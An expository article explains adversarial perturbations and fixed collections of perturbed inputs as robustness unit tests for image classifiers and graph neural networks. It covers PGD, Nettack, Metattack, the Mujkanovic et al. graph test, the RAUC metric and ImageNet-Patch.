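# Fixed collections of perturbed inputs as a first test of model robustness

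## Adversarial perturbations and the ways of testing against them

Adversarial perturbations are slight changes to an input, made to cause a machine learning model to give a wrong answer. A robustness unit test is a stored set of inputs changed in this way, which anyone can run against a new model as a first check. The name comes from Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, who published a collection of perturbed graphs for this purpose in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) and warned that it does not replace an attack designed for the model being tested. A defense is any change to the data, training or architecture that aims to make a model withstand adversarial perturbations.

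Ordinary testing rarely finds adversarial inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but someone who deliberately searches for one may find it quickly.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

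Goodfellow and colleagues explain this using a model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so changes of 0.007 add up to roughly 1,050 times the size of an average weight. Real networks are not linear, but they seem to be linear enough for the method to work.

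### Budgets and robust accuracy

A test needs a limit on how much an attacker may change the input, because an attacker with no limit could replace the panda with a gibbon. This limit is called the perturbation budget. For images, it is usually a maximum change per pixel, written $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues assume that changes this small do not alter the image's true class, so the classifier's answer should not change either. They concede that real attackers do not have to stay within this limit, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

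Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the budget allows. For $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a model $f$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right],$$

where $B(x_i)$ contains every input within the budget of $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single bad $x'$ anywhere in $B(x_i)$ costs the model that input.

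Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly, because $B(x_i)$ contains too many candidates to check. Instead, they search for an $x'$ that the model gets wrong and report how many inputs have none that the search can find. This search, called an attack, can miss such an $x'$, so it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Lower bounds come from certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input.

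### Graphs, and how a network classifies a node

A graph is a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. The standard example is Cora, a network of scientific papers. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version with 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper has a record of its words, from a vocabulary of 1,433. The task is to sort the papers into seven topics, with only 20 labeled papers per topic for training.

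A graph neural network does this by mixing each paper's words with those of its neighbours. Every node starts with a vector of its own features. In each layer, the network combines a node's vector with those of the nodes it links to, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. As the textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* explains, a node's vector contains information about its direct neighbours after one layer, and about their neighbours too after two. A final step turns the vector into a probability for each topic.

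The graph convolutional network, or GCN, is the model Kipf and Welling built on this plan. It has two layers:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W_0\right) W_1\right).$$

Here $X$ holds the papers' words, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the learned weights. $\hat{A}$ is the table of links, in which every node is also linked to itself and links to heavily cited papers are scaled down. The GCN has no defense, and graph researchers use it as the baseline because a defense has little point if the plain GCN does as well under attack.

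Mixing a paper's vector with those of the papers it is linked to helps because papers mostly cite others on their own topic. An attacker can exploit this by adding a false citation. A paper with three links mixes four vectors, including its own, and one false citation adds a fifth from the wrong topic.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, tested their attack, Nettack, on a version of Cora with 2,810 papers. In each of five runs, they picked 40 target papers that their own model classified correctly: the ten clearest cases, the ten most marginal and 20 at random. For a target with $d$ links, Nettack could make $d + 2$ changes, each adding or removing a link or a word. They then retrained a GCN on the altered network, and the share of targets it classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%.

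That budget is generous, since it exceeds the number of links the target originally had, but around three changes were typically enough on the model used to plan the attack. The choice of changes also mattered more than their number. When Zügner and colleagues instead linked the targets to random papers on other topics, the GCN still classified 61% of them correctly.

Nettack is a local attack, which targets one node at a time. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy on many nodes with a single set of changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) introduced the first global poisoning attack (poisoning is explained below) a year after Nettack. Local and global attacks need different budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the global budget as a share of all edges in the graph, so a 5% budget allows 400 changes in a graph with 8,000 edges. Their local budget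 is a share of the target node's own edges, so a 70% budget allows seven changes if the target has ten edges.

An attacker can lower a model's accuracy on a target without altering the target itself. When Nettack could alter only the surroundings of five of each target's neighbours, the GCN's accuracy on the targets still fell to 67%.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) distinguishes evasion from poisoning by when the attacker alters the data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model already trained on clean data, as in the panda example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data before the model trains on it, as in the Cora experiment with the GCN. Poisoning is a natural concern for citation networks because the unlabeled papers are already in the graph during training. It is also harder to plan than evasion because each candidate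 change leads to a differently trained model.

### How a gradient attack works

Most strong attacks on images reuse the machinery of training. Training computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, changes with each weight, and then moves the weights to lower it. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves the pixels to raise it:

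1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the harmful direction for each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in its harmful direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps a thousand times.

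In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right),$$

with step size $\alpha$, loss $L$ and projection $\Pi$. The procedure goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss. The panda came from a one-step version with no repetition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and it was still the standard benchmark attack eight years later, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

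To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment could not rule out rare, much worse points that gradients do not lead to.

The attack has to be modified for graphs, because a citation is either present or absent and can't be changed by a fraction. One solution, which Mujkanovic and colleagues describe, is to treat links as if they could take any value between 0 and 1 and run the same loop. The attacker then uses the resulting values as probabilities of flipping each link, draws several graphs at random and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. Nettack doesn't use gradients for links. It scores every permitted single change,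 makes the most harmful one and repeats until the budget runs out. Zügner and colleagues chose this method, though it sounds slower, because the gradient was often a poor estimate of the effect of flipping a link and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### What the attacker knows

An attack that computes gradients through a model needs the model's parameters and is called white-box. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs but can still find adversarial perturbations. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes methods that estimate the gradient from repeated queries or search along the boundary between two classes, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

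A transfer attack can also do without queries. The attacker makes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then applies it to the target. For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues planned their changes on a simplified GCN without its nonlinear step. The same changes lowered accuracy on the full GCN and on two models of other designs. Accuracy on the targets fell from 84% to 17% for a column network, which also mixes in neighbours' features, and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which learns from the links alone.

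Perturbations usually lose some strength when transferred, though. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images, kept more than 64% accuracy against transferred perturbations but only 46% against white-box PGD. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 46%, and testing with only the transfer attack would have overestimated it by at least 18 points.

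An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular model and its defense. White-box access alone doesn't make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has every parameter of a model can still run a standard attack that the defense happens to thwart, for example because one of its components makes the gradients useless. Mujkanovic and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if it takes no account of changes made to the model. In their graph experiments, non-adaptive attacks are computed on a plain GCN and transferred to the defense.

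### Stored inputs, stored procedures and tailored attacks

In software, a unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the known right answer. A test for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Programmers keep these tests and rerun them after every change. A failure means something is broken, but code that passes may still fail on inputs the test doesn't include.

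Calling a fixed collection of perturbed inputs a "unit test", a term borrowed from programming, suggests a check that is quick, identical for everyone and clear in its result. But a programmer writes a unit test for a particular function, with its likely mistakes in mind, while the perturbations in a fixed collection come from attacks on other models, often older than the one being tested.

The robustness unit test of Mujkanovic and colleagues examines the model, but *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a unit test for the attack. The test replaces the last layer of a classifier so that a successful perturbation is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses it is too weak to support any claim of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses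 failed this check.

Testing a model against known attacks can mean several things. One is to use a fixed collection, which stores the perturbed inputs themselves, so every model is tested on the same altered pixels or links. The tester needs only the model's predictions or, for poisoning, the ability to train the model on the altered data.

A stored procedure is a piece of attack code, such as PGD with a set step size and number of steps. When run on a new model, it uses that model's gradients or outputs to produce new perturbations. Some procedures need no manual tuning, but Zimmermann and colleagues point out that they are not guaranteed to work well on every model.

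To build a tailored attack, a person first reads the defense and works out where it might fail. The attacker may then write a new loss, replace a component that blocks the gradients, or narrow the search. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built such attacks against thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They concluded that the work cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

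The three kinds of test can give very different results on Jaccard-GCN. This defense deletes links between papers that have few words in common and then runs an ordinary GCN. Attacks on an undefended GCN tend to add such links, so the filter can remove many of them from a stored graph. A standard procedure rerun on the new model may also waste its budget on links that the filter removes, if it ignores the filter. An attacker who has read the defense can search only among links that the filter lets through. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to get a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN.

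## How the collection of perturbed graphs was built and how it is run

Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted to know how well published defenses for graph neural networks would hold up against attacks designed for each of them. The attacks produced many altered citation networks, and a collection of these became the robustness unit test. Each stored graph is therefore a strong attack on one particular model.

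### The eight models

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses and grouped them by whether they change the graph, the training or the architecture of the network. Before running any experiments, they chose seven that covered these groups, so they could not favour the defenses that turned out to be easiest to break.

Three of the seven try to repair the graph:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes links between papers that share few words.
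- SVD-GCN simplifies the table of links before training. It uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into patterns ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. The idea came from the observation that Nettack's changes mostly show up in the weaker patterns.
- ProGNN learns a corrected graph and the weights of a GCN at the same time. Penalties push the corrected graph towards few links and few independent patterns.

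GRAND changes the training instead. It generates several randomly altered versions of the data and penalizes the network for giving different answers on them.

The other three change how the network mixes a paper's vector with those of its neighbours:

- GNNGuard gives more weight to neighbours with similar features and recalculates these weights in every layer.
- RGCN represents each paper by a mean and a variance rather than a single vector, and gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance.
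- Soft-Median-GDC first spreads each paper's links to others nearby in the network. It then combines neighbours using a softened median, which a few extreme values move less than they would move an average.

The eighth model is the plain GCN, which is both a target and the yardstick for the others.

Many of the defenses did badly under attack with their inventors' recommended settings. To avoid dismissing a defense because of poorly chosen settings, Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that improved robustness to adaptive attacks without changing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the GCN in the same way. Anyone who runs the test should probably also tune both the defense and the GCN, since a carefully tuned defense could beat an untuned GCN through tuning alone.

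### The two citation networks

The data are two networks of scientific papers. Cora ML has 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, and Citeseer has 2,110 papers and 3,668 links. The name "Cora ML" does not always refer to the same network. *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a network with exactly 2,485 papers and 5,069 links as "Cora", and gives Cora-ML 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Someone who downloads a clean graph under the right name may get the wrong one. The stored changes make sense only on the graph the attacker planned them for, so the number of papers is worth checking first.

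Mujkanovic and colleagues randomly assigned 10% of each network's papers to training, 10% to validation (choosing settings) and 80% to testing. Cora ML therefore had about 250 papers with known topics for training and almost 2,000 for testing. They made five splits and repeated the attacks on each.

The budget for global attacks went up to 15% of all links, or 760 changes in Cora ML and 550 in Citeseer. Adding or deleting a link counts as one change.

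### The four global attacks

The attacks differ in how they choose links and in whether they take account of training:

- FGA, the fast gradient attack, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every possible link once. It then flips the links that should do the most damage according to that gradient. It is crude but fast, which makes it useful for trying out ideas.
- PGD adjusts all links together over many rounds, using fractional values for them along the way.
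- Metattack is a poisoning attack. It computes the gradient through the training process itself, and so estimates how changing a link would affect the model that results from training on the altered graph. It flips the most promising link, recomputes and continues until the budget runs out.
- Meta-PGD, which Mujkanovic and colleagues developed, also computes gradients through training but adjusts all links together, as PGD does.

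For evasion, they used FGA and PGD. For poisoning, they reused the graphs from the evasion attacks and also ran Metattack and Meta-PGD. PGD was usually the strongest attack for evasion, and Metattack or Meta-PGD for poisoning.

These are standard procedures, and most of the work lay in adapting them to each defense. Some defenses delete every link that scores below a threshold. This gives a gradient attack no useful signal, because a tiny change to a deleted link doesn't affect the output. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced such steps with smooth approximations, or switched them off while computing the gradient. They then measured the damage on the unmodified defense.

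The attack on ProGNN needed several adjustments and succeeded only with all of them together. When they attacked a trained ProGNN with PGD and used the resulting graph for poisoning, the attack worked only if the new training run started from the same random seed. They therefore trained several copies with different seeds and attacked a randomly chosen copy in each round. One of ProGNN's penalties made training these copies slow, so they left it out, which did not weaken the attack. Meta-PGD also tended to stall, so they started it from a strong perturbation that it had already found for the GCN.

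### The envelope curve

No single attack was the strongest at every budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues combined them into one "envelope curve" per model, which shows the model's lowest accuracy under any attack at each budget. They also tested each model on the perturbations that worked best against the others and included those results in the curve, though this usually made little difference.

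The table shows how this works for poisoning, with invented accuracies.

| Budget (share of links) | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN under PGD | 84% | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| GCN under Metattack | 84% | 76% | 71% | 64% |
| GCN under Meta-PGD | 84% | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Envelope for the GCN | 84% | 76% | 68% | 58% |
| Envelope for a defense | 78% | 74% | 69% | 60% |

The envelope never rises as the budget grows, because an attacker who may change 10% of links can choose to change only 5%. If all three attacks had left the GCN at 70% or more with a 10% budget, its envelope at that budget would still be 68%, the same as at 5%.

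Like the result of any single attack, the envelope is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### The relative area under the curve

Whole curves are hard to compare by eye, especially when they cross. The area under the curve can summarize each one, but for global attacks it depends on the largest budget included, because accuracy keeps falling as the attacker changes more links, even at budgets that no longer seem reasonable.

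Mujkanovic and colleagues found a natural stopping point in a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a network that classifies each paper by its words alone. It is less accurate than a GCN on a clean graph, but changing links has no effect on it. Once an attack pushes a graph neural network below the MLP, the user would do better to throw the links away. The relative area under the curve, or RAUC, counts only the area above the MLP's accuracy, up to that point:

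$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the envelope's accuracy at budget $b$, linearly interpolated between the tested budgets, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the envelope drops to $a_{\text{MLP}}$. Mujkanovic and colleagues then rescale the result so that 0% corresponds to the MLP and 100% to a model that is always right.

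Suppose the MLP in the example has an accuracy of 60%. Between budgets of 0% and 2%, the GCN's envelope is on average 20 points above the MLP's accuracy, which gives an area of 20 × 2 = 40. Between 2% and 5%, it is on average 12 points above, which adds 12 × 3 = 36. The envelope then falls by two points for each further 1% of links and reaches 60% at a budget of 9%. Over this last range it is on average 4 points above, which adds 4 × 4 = 16. The total area is 92.

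A perfect model would stay 40 points above the MLP at every budget. If its area is measured up to the largest tested budget, 15%, it is 600, so the GCN's rescaled RAUC is 92/600, or 15.3%. For comparison, attacks designed for the real GCN on Cora ML reduced its RAUC to 12% for poisoning and 21% for evasion.

The same calculation for the defense in the bottom row gives an area of 89 and a RAUC of 14.8%. The defense beats the GCN by one point at a 5% budget and by two points at 10%, but its RAUC is slightly lower because it starts six points behind on the clean graph. The RAUC penalizes models that gain robustness by giving up a lot of accuracy on the clean graph, but it can hide an advantage at the budgets a user cares about, so it makes sense to look at both the RAUC and the accuracy at those budgets.

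### What the collection contains

Song and colleagues, who used the test on their own method, count about 2,700 graphs. They describe five splits of the Cora ML and Citeseer networks for each attacked model, with evasion and poisoning attacks on each split and budgets from 0% to 15%. Eight models, two networks, five splits and two kinds of attack make 160 combinations, with about 17 graphs for each, presumably one per budget.

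Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran local attacks, each aimed at a single paper. For each split they drew 120 target papers in six groups of 20, from papers with one link to papers with 15 to 25. The attacker could change up to twice as many links as the target had, which was enough to get virtually every target misclassified. Besides Nettack, FGA and PGD, they used a greedy brute-force search, which was usually the most effective.

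The unit test probably leaves these local attacks out, although the project page at the Technische Universität München does not list the contents of the collection. Each local attack produces a separate graph for its target, so 120 targets, five splits, two networks and eight models would require 9,600 graphs for one budget and one kind of attack, far more than the collection's 2,700. The budgets that Song and colleagues report also match the global attacks, and Mujkanovic and colleagues propose the test directly after an experiment on how global attacks transfer between models.

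If so, the test measures average accuracy over a whole network. It gives little information about how easily an attacker could get one particular paper misclassified, which may matter more to someone trying to protect, for example, a single account in a social network.

### Running the test on a new model

For evasion, the tester follows these steps:

1. Load the clean graph and one of the five splits.
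2. Train the new model on the clean graph, using the training papers from that split.
3. Leave its weights alone, replace the clean graph with each stored evasion graph for the same split, and record the accuracy on the test papers.

For poisoning, the tester trains the model from scratch on each stored poisoning graph and measures its accuracy on that graph. In both cases, the tester also runs a tuned GCN the same way.

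Keeping the stored splits is important because the attacker planned the changes around a model trained on particular papers. Choosing new training papers may weaken the attack for reasons unrelated to the defense.

Poisoning takes much more computing time than evasion because every poisoning graph requires a new training run, while one trained model can classify all the evasion graphs for its split. If half of the 2,700 graphs are for poisoning, one pass through them takes about 1,350 runs. That is easy with a GCN, which trains quickly on networks of this size, but it takes a lot of computing time with a model like ProGNN.

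One pass is also not really enough, because neural networks start from random weights and the accuracy of the trained model varies with them. An early attack on ProGNN worked for one seed but not for others, so this variation can decide whether an attack seems to succeed. The usual remedy is to train with several seeds and average the results. For example, *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper on a defense called CSGNN, gives averages over ten runs.

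For each model, the tester should first average the results for each stored graph over the seeds, then pick the graph with the lowest average. Picking the lowest individual run instead would confuse strong attacks with unlucky seeds and make a model whose training is erratic look less robust than it is.

The next step is to subtract the GCN's lowest accuracy from the new model's lowest accuracy at the same budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot their results this way, with the GCN as a flat line at zero, and *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* does the same for its unit-test results. Suppose that at a 5% budget the GCN's lowest accuracy is 68%, and a new defense scores between 72% and 79% on seven of the eight stored graphs but 66% on the eighth. The defense's average is above 68%, but its margin over the GCN is minus two percentage points, because an attacker would use the eighth graph.

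The tester has to compare the two models using the graph on which each performs worst. If the tester used only a graph made to attack the GCN, the new defense could score higher simply because the attack was designed for the GCN.

Even with this precaution, the comparison favours the new model. The collection contains graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed to break the GCN, but none designed to break the new model, because it did not exist yet. The new model could therefore show a positive margin without being more robust than the GCN. A margin of zero or less is more informative, since the new model has then failed to beat the GCN despite this advantage.

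### The rule for passing and failing

If at least one stored graph "diminishes the robustness gains" of a defense, Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the defense is not robust in the worst case. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, under which one such graph is enough for a defense to fail, however well the model does on the others.

Under this rule, a tester can stop after a failure but has to run the whole collection before reporting a pass. Song and colleagues used only the poisoning graphs made against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. Good results on those four sets don't show whether one of the remaining graphs would have done more damage.

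Mujkanovic and colleagues don't specify how large a loss must be to count under the rule. Suppose a defense's inventors report that it beats the GCN by ten points, but its lead falls to four on the worst stored graph. The original figure was too high, but the defense still beats the GCN on every stored graph. Reporting the remaining margin at each budget is therefore more informative than reporting "pass" or "fail".

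There is no matching rule for calling a model robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues call the collection a "bare minimum" and use SVD-GCN to illustrate the danger of trusting a pass. An attack designed for SVD-GCN breaks it completely, yet the model would partly pass a version of the test that left out the graphs made against it. The main disagreement about such tests is over what a pass can count for.

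### Limits of scope

Both networks are small and sparse, with an average of about four links per paper in Cora ML and three and a half in Citeseer. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that most of the defenses could hardly run on anything larger, although the team tried one adaptive attack on a network of 170,000 papers. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) notes that researchers developed and compared most graph attacks on small networks with few links per node, such as Cora, and that weaknesses went undetected as a result.

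Results can differ even between two such similar networks. Under global attack, GRAND was among the better defenses on Citeseer but was less impressive on Cora ML. A model that does well on both may not do well on a social network or a map of financial transactions, where nodes may have hundreds of links and linked nodes may have little in common.

The attacks change only links. They don't add new papers or alter the words of existing ones, as Nettack can, so the test favours models that rely heavily on words. The MLP ignores links altogether, so its accuracy is the same on every stored graph as on the clean one, and it is more accurate than the GCN once the attack budget is large enough. It is still a poor defense for a citation network, because it doesn't benefit from the links even when they are intact. Testers should therefore report accuracy on the clean graph next to the results on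 the stored ones, and should not treat the test as evidence of robustness to changes in the text.

None of the seven defenses uses adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed inputs that an attack keeps generating during training. Mądry and colleagues trained image networks this way to resist PGD. An adversarially trained graph network may have different weak points from a model that filters links or takes medians, and the collection contains no graphs made by attacking such a network.

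## The case for running a fixed collection first

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend their collection as a first test of a defense that takes little effort. If the defense fails on attacks made for other models, a more sophisticated attack isn't needed to show that it is weak. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) make much the same case for images in *ImageNet-Patch* and describe their collection as a quick first step in evaluating a new defense.

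### Why a stored failure counts

Robust accuracy depends on the worst case in $B(x_i)$, the set of all versions of input $x_i$ within the budget. Let $S_i$ be the few versions that the collection stores. If every stored version is within the budget, $S_i$ is a part of $B(x_i)$, and so

$$\min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right] \;\le\; \min_{x' \in S_i} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right].$$

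Any stored version that fools the model is also in $B(x_i)$, which may contain others that fool it too. The inequality holds for each input and therefore for the average over inputs, so the accuracy on the collection is at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

Suppose a defended model has a claimed robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images, but it classifies only 550 of them correctly under all their stored perturbations. Its robust accuracy on those images is at most 55%, so the claim is false regardless of what further experiments show. If the model had classified 700 correctly, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 70%, so the claim could be true or false.

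Whether a single failure refutes a robustness claim depends on the type of claim. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) separates certified claims from empirical ones. A certificate guarantees the answer on a particular input, so one counterexample within the guaranteed range refutes it. A reported robust accuracy of 60% means the model gets 40% of inputs wrong, so one fooled image doesn't refute it, but a failure rate above 40% would. A single perturbed citation network can refute an accuracy claim, because one stored graph gives an accuracy over almost 2,000 test papers.

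### Taking the worst case before the average

The derivation takes the minimum for each image, then averages those minimums. Reversing the order can change the result a lot. In this example, a model classifies four images, each with three stored perturbations, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 | Perturbation 3 | Right on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
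| Image 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Nine of the twelve answers are right, so the average accuracy is 75%. But an attacker who can pick a perturbation for each image will fool the model on images 1, 2 and 4, leaving it right on only 25% of the images. Reporting the most damaging column doesn't reveal this drop, because accuracy is 75% in every column.

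Goodfellow's *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) shows how large this error can become. If each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different one of 100 images, the model has 99% accuracy under every single attack, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image fools it every time. Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, is to run all the attacks on each image and keep whichever works. Carlini and colleagues also recommend it, though they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the bundled result. That is likely when one attack is much stronger than the rest, but less likely when a collection's perturbations are similar in strength and fool the model on different images.

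The tester should take the minimum over the choices the attacker has. A global attacker on a citation network must choose one altered network for all the papers, so the tester looks for the stored graph with the lowest accuracy. Picking the worst graph separately for each paper would give a figure that no single attack within the budget achieves. Some image attackers face similar limits. Goodfellow mentions an attacker who doesn't know the starting image in advance and has to act quickly, and one using a service that bans accounts caught trying one attack after another.

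Published results on fixed collections often give only average accuracy. An average is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a looser one than the share of images the model classifies correctly under every stored perturbation. If each image has $k$ stored perturbations and the model's average accuracy is $a$, that share lies between $1 - k(1-a)$, or zero if that is negative, and $a$. The share is lowest when the wrong answers are spread over as many images as possible. The example above is at this minimum, since $1 - 3 \times 0.25$ is 25%. With ten perturbations per image, the share can be zero at any average of 90% or less.

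A tester who has kept the individual predictions can tighten the bound without running the model again, by grouping the predictions by original image and counting the images with no wrong answer.

### What a screen saves

The alternative to a screen is to read the defense and design an attack for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed half an hour to do this for Jaccard-GCN, but three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN. Both defenses clean up the graph and then run an ordinary GCN on it, so the difference would have been hard to predict. These times are also for experienced attackers, and a first working attack may still be far from the strongest one.

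Running a collection mostly takes computing time, and nobody has to think of anything new while it runs.

As a rough calculation, suppose the screen takes an hour, a tailored attack takes three eight-hour days, and a share $q$ of new defenses fail the screen badly enough that no tailored attack is needed. Screening first then takes an average of $1 + 24(1-q)$ hours per defense, compared with 24 hours for starting with the tailored attack, so it saves time if $q$ is above 1/24, or about 4%. For a defense as easy to attack as Jaccard-GCN, the screen takes longer than the attack, but the tester usually doesn't know beforehand how easy a defense will be to attack.

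Some evidence suggests that $q$ is well above 4%, at least for images. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that unmodified existing attacks had broken "an unfortunately large number of defenses". They gave no count, and the attacks were rerun on each model, which usually makes them stronger than stored inputs. They also estimated that about one paper re-evaluates old defenses for every ten that propose new ones. A defense that its inventors test badly may therefore never be tested again, and a reviewer can more easily ask them to run a public collection than to spend three days designing attacks.

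How much time a fixed collection saves depends on who does the testing. In an earlier re-evaluation that Carlini and colleagues cite, the attackers spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them. Outsiders have to get a defense running before they can test it on the collection, so the collection spares them only the smaller part of the work. The defense's inventors already have a running model, and they gain the most from an early warning.

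Stored perturbations can also reveal failures that white-box PGD, a seemingly stronger test, misses. PGD can fail against a defense whose gradients are useless, but a perturbation made on another model doesn't depend on those gradients. Carlini and colleagues find transfer attacks particularly successful against such defenses, and recommend using a surrogate model as similar to the target as possible, or several surrogates at once.

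Carlini and colleagues think evaluations with non-adaptive attacks have very little value as evidence for a defense, but they call resisting those attacks "necessary but not sufficient". The argument for using a fixed collection as a screen depends only on that resistance being necessary.

### From Foolbox to ImageNet-Patch

*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a Python package for attacking models, includes an early form of the idea. At the time, most published attacks had no public code or worked with only one machine learning framework, and implementations of the same attack often differed in their details. Foolbox collected more than 15 attacks behind a common interface. Its "Precomputed Images Attack" takes a set of images and a perturbed version of each from the user, then checks whether the model misclassifies the perturbed versions. It needs only the model's final answers.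 Foolbox did not come with a collection of perturbed images, so two testers would get comparable results only if they shared theirs.

Pintor and colleagues supplied such a collection. Their perturbations are patches, small squares that replace part of an image. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 5% of the area. The budget limits the patch's size but not its colours, and anyone can see the patch. An attacker could print one as a sticker and put it on a real object.

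They made ten patches, each intended to make models see a particular object, such as a banana, a sock or an electric guitar. To make a patch $\delta$ for a target class $y_t$, they minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L\left(x_j \oplus A\delta,\; y_t;\; \theta_m\right)\right],$$

where $x_j \oplus A\delta$ is training image $j$ with the patch pasted on, $A$ is a random rotation and shift, and $\theta_m$ stands for one of three networks: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. The loss $L$ is low when the network answers with the target class. Each patch thus has to work on three networks, on 20 pictures of different things, and at any angle up to 22.5 degrees either way. Pintor and colleagues hoped that a patch meeting all these demands would also work on networks outside the three.

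They then pasted each patch, at random angles and positions, onto 5,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, producing 50,000 stored images. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image models, uses the same 5,000 originals.

Pintor and colleagues ran 127 published models on the collection and gave separate results for 15 of them, in five groups of three. The table shows the average for each group.

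| Group | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, patched images | Answers with the patch's target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three networks used to make the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% |
| Other networks with standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% |
| Training on altered images (augmentation) | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% |
| Training on much more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% |

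The patches are much less effective on new networks but still lower the standard ones' accuracy by about 24 points. They rarely make a new network predict the intended class, though they do raise that class's rank. GoogLeNet ranks it first for 9% of the patched images and in the top ten for 48%.

In Pintor and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained models lost 14.5 points of accuracy and the standard models lost 23.6, although the paper describes the two losses as about the same. Losses varied widely within the augmentation group, where one model's accuracy fell from 57% to 19% and another's from 77% to 63%.

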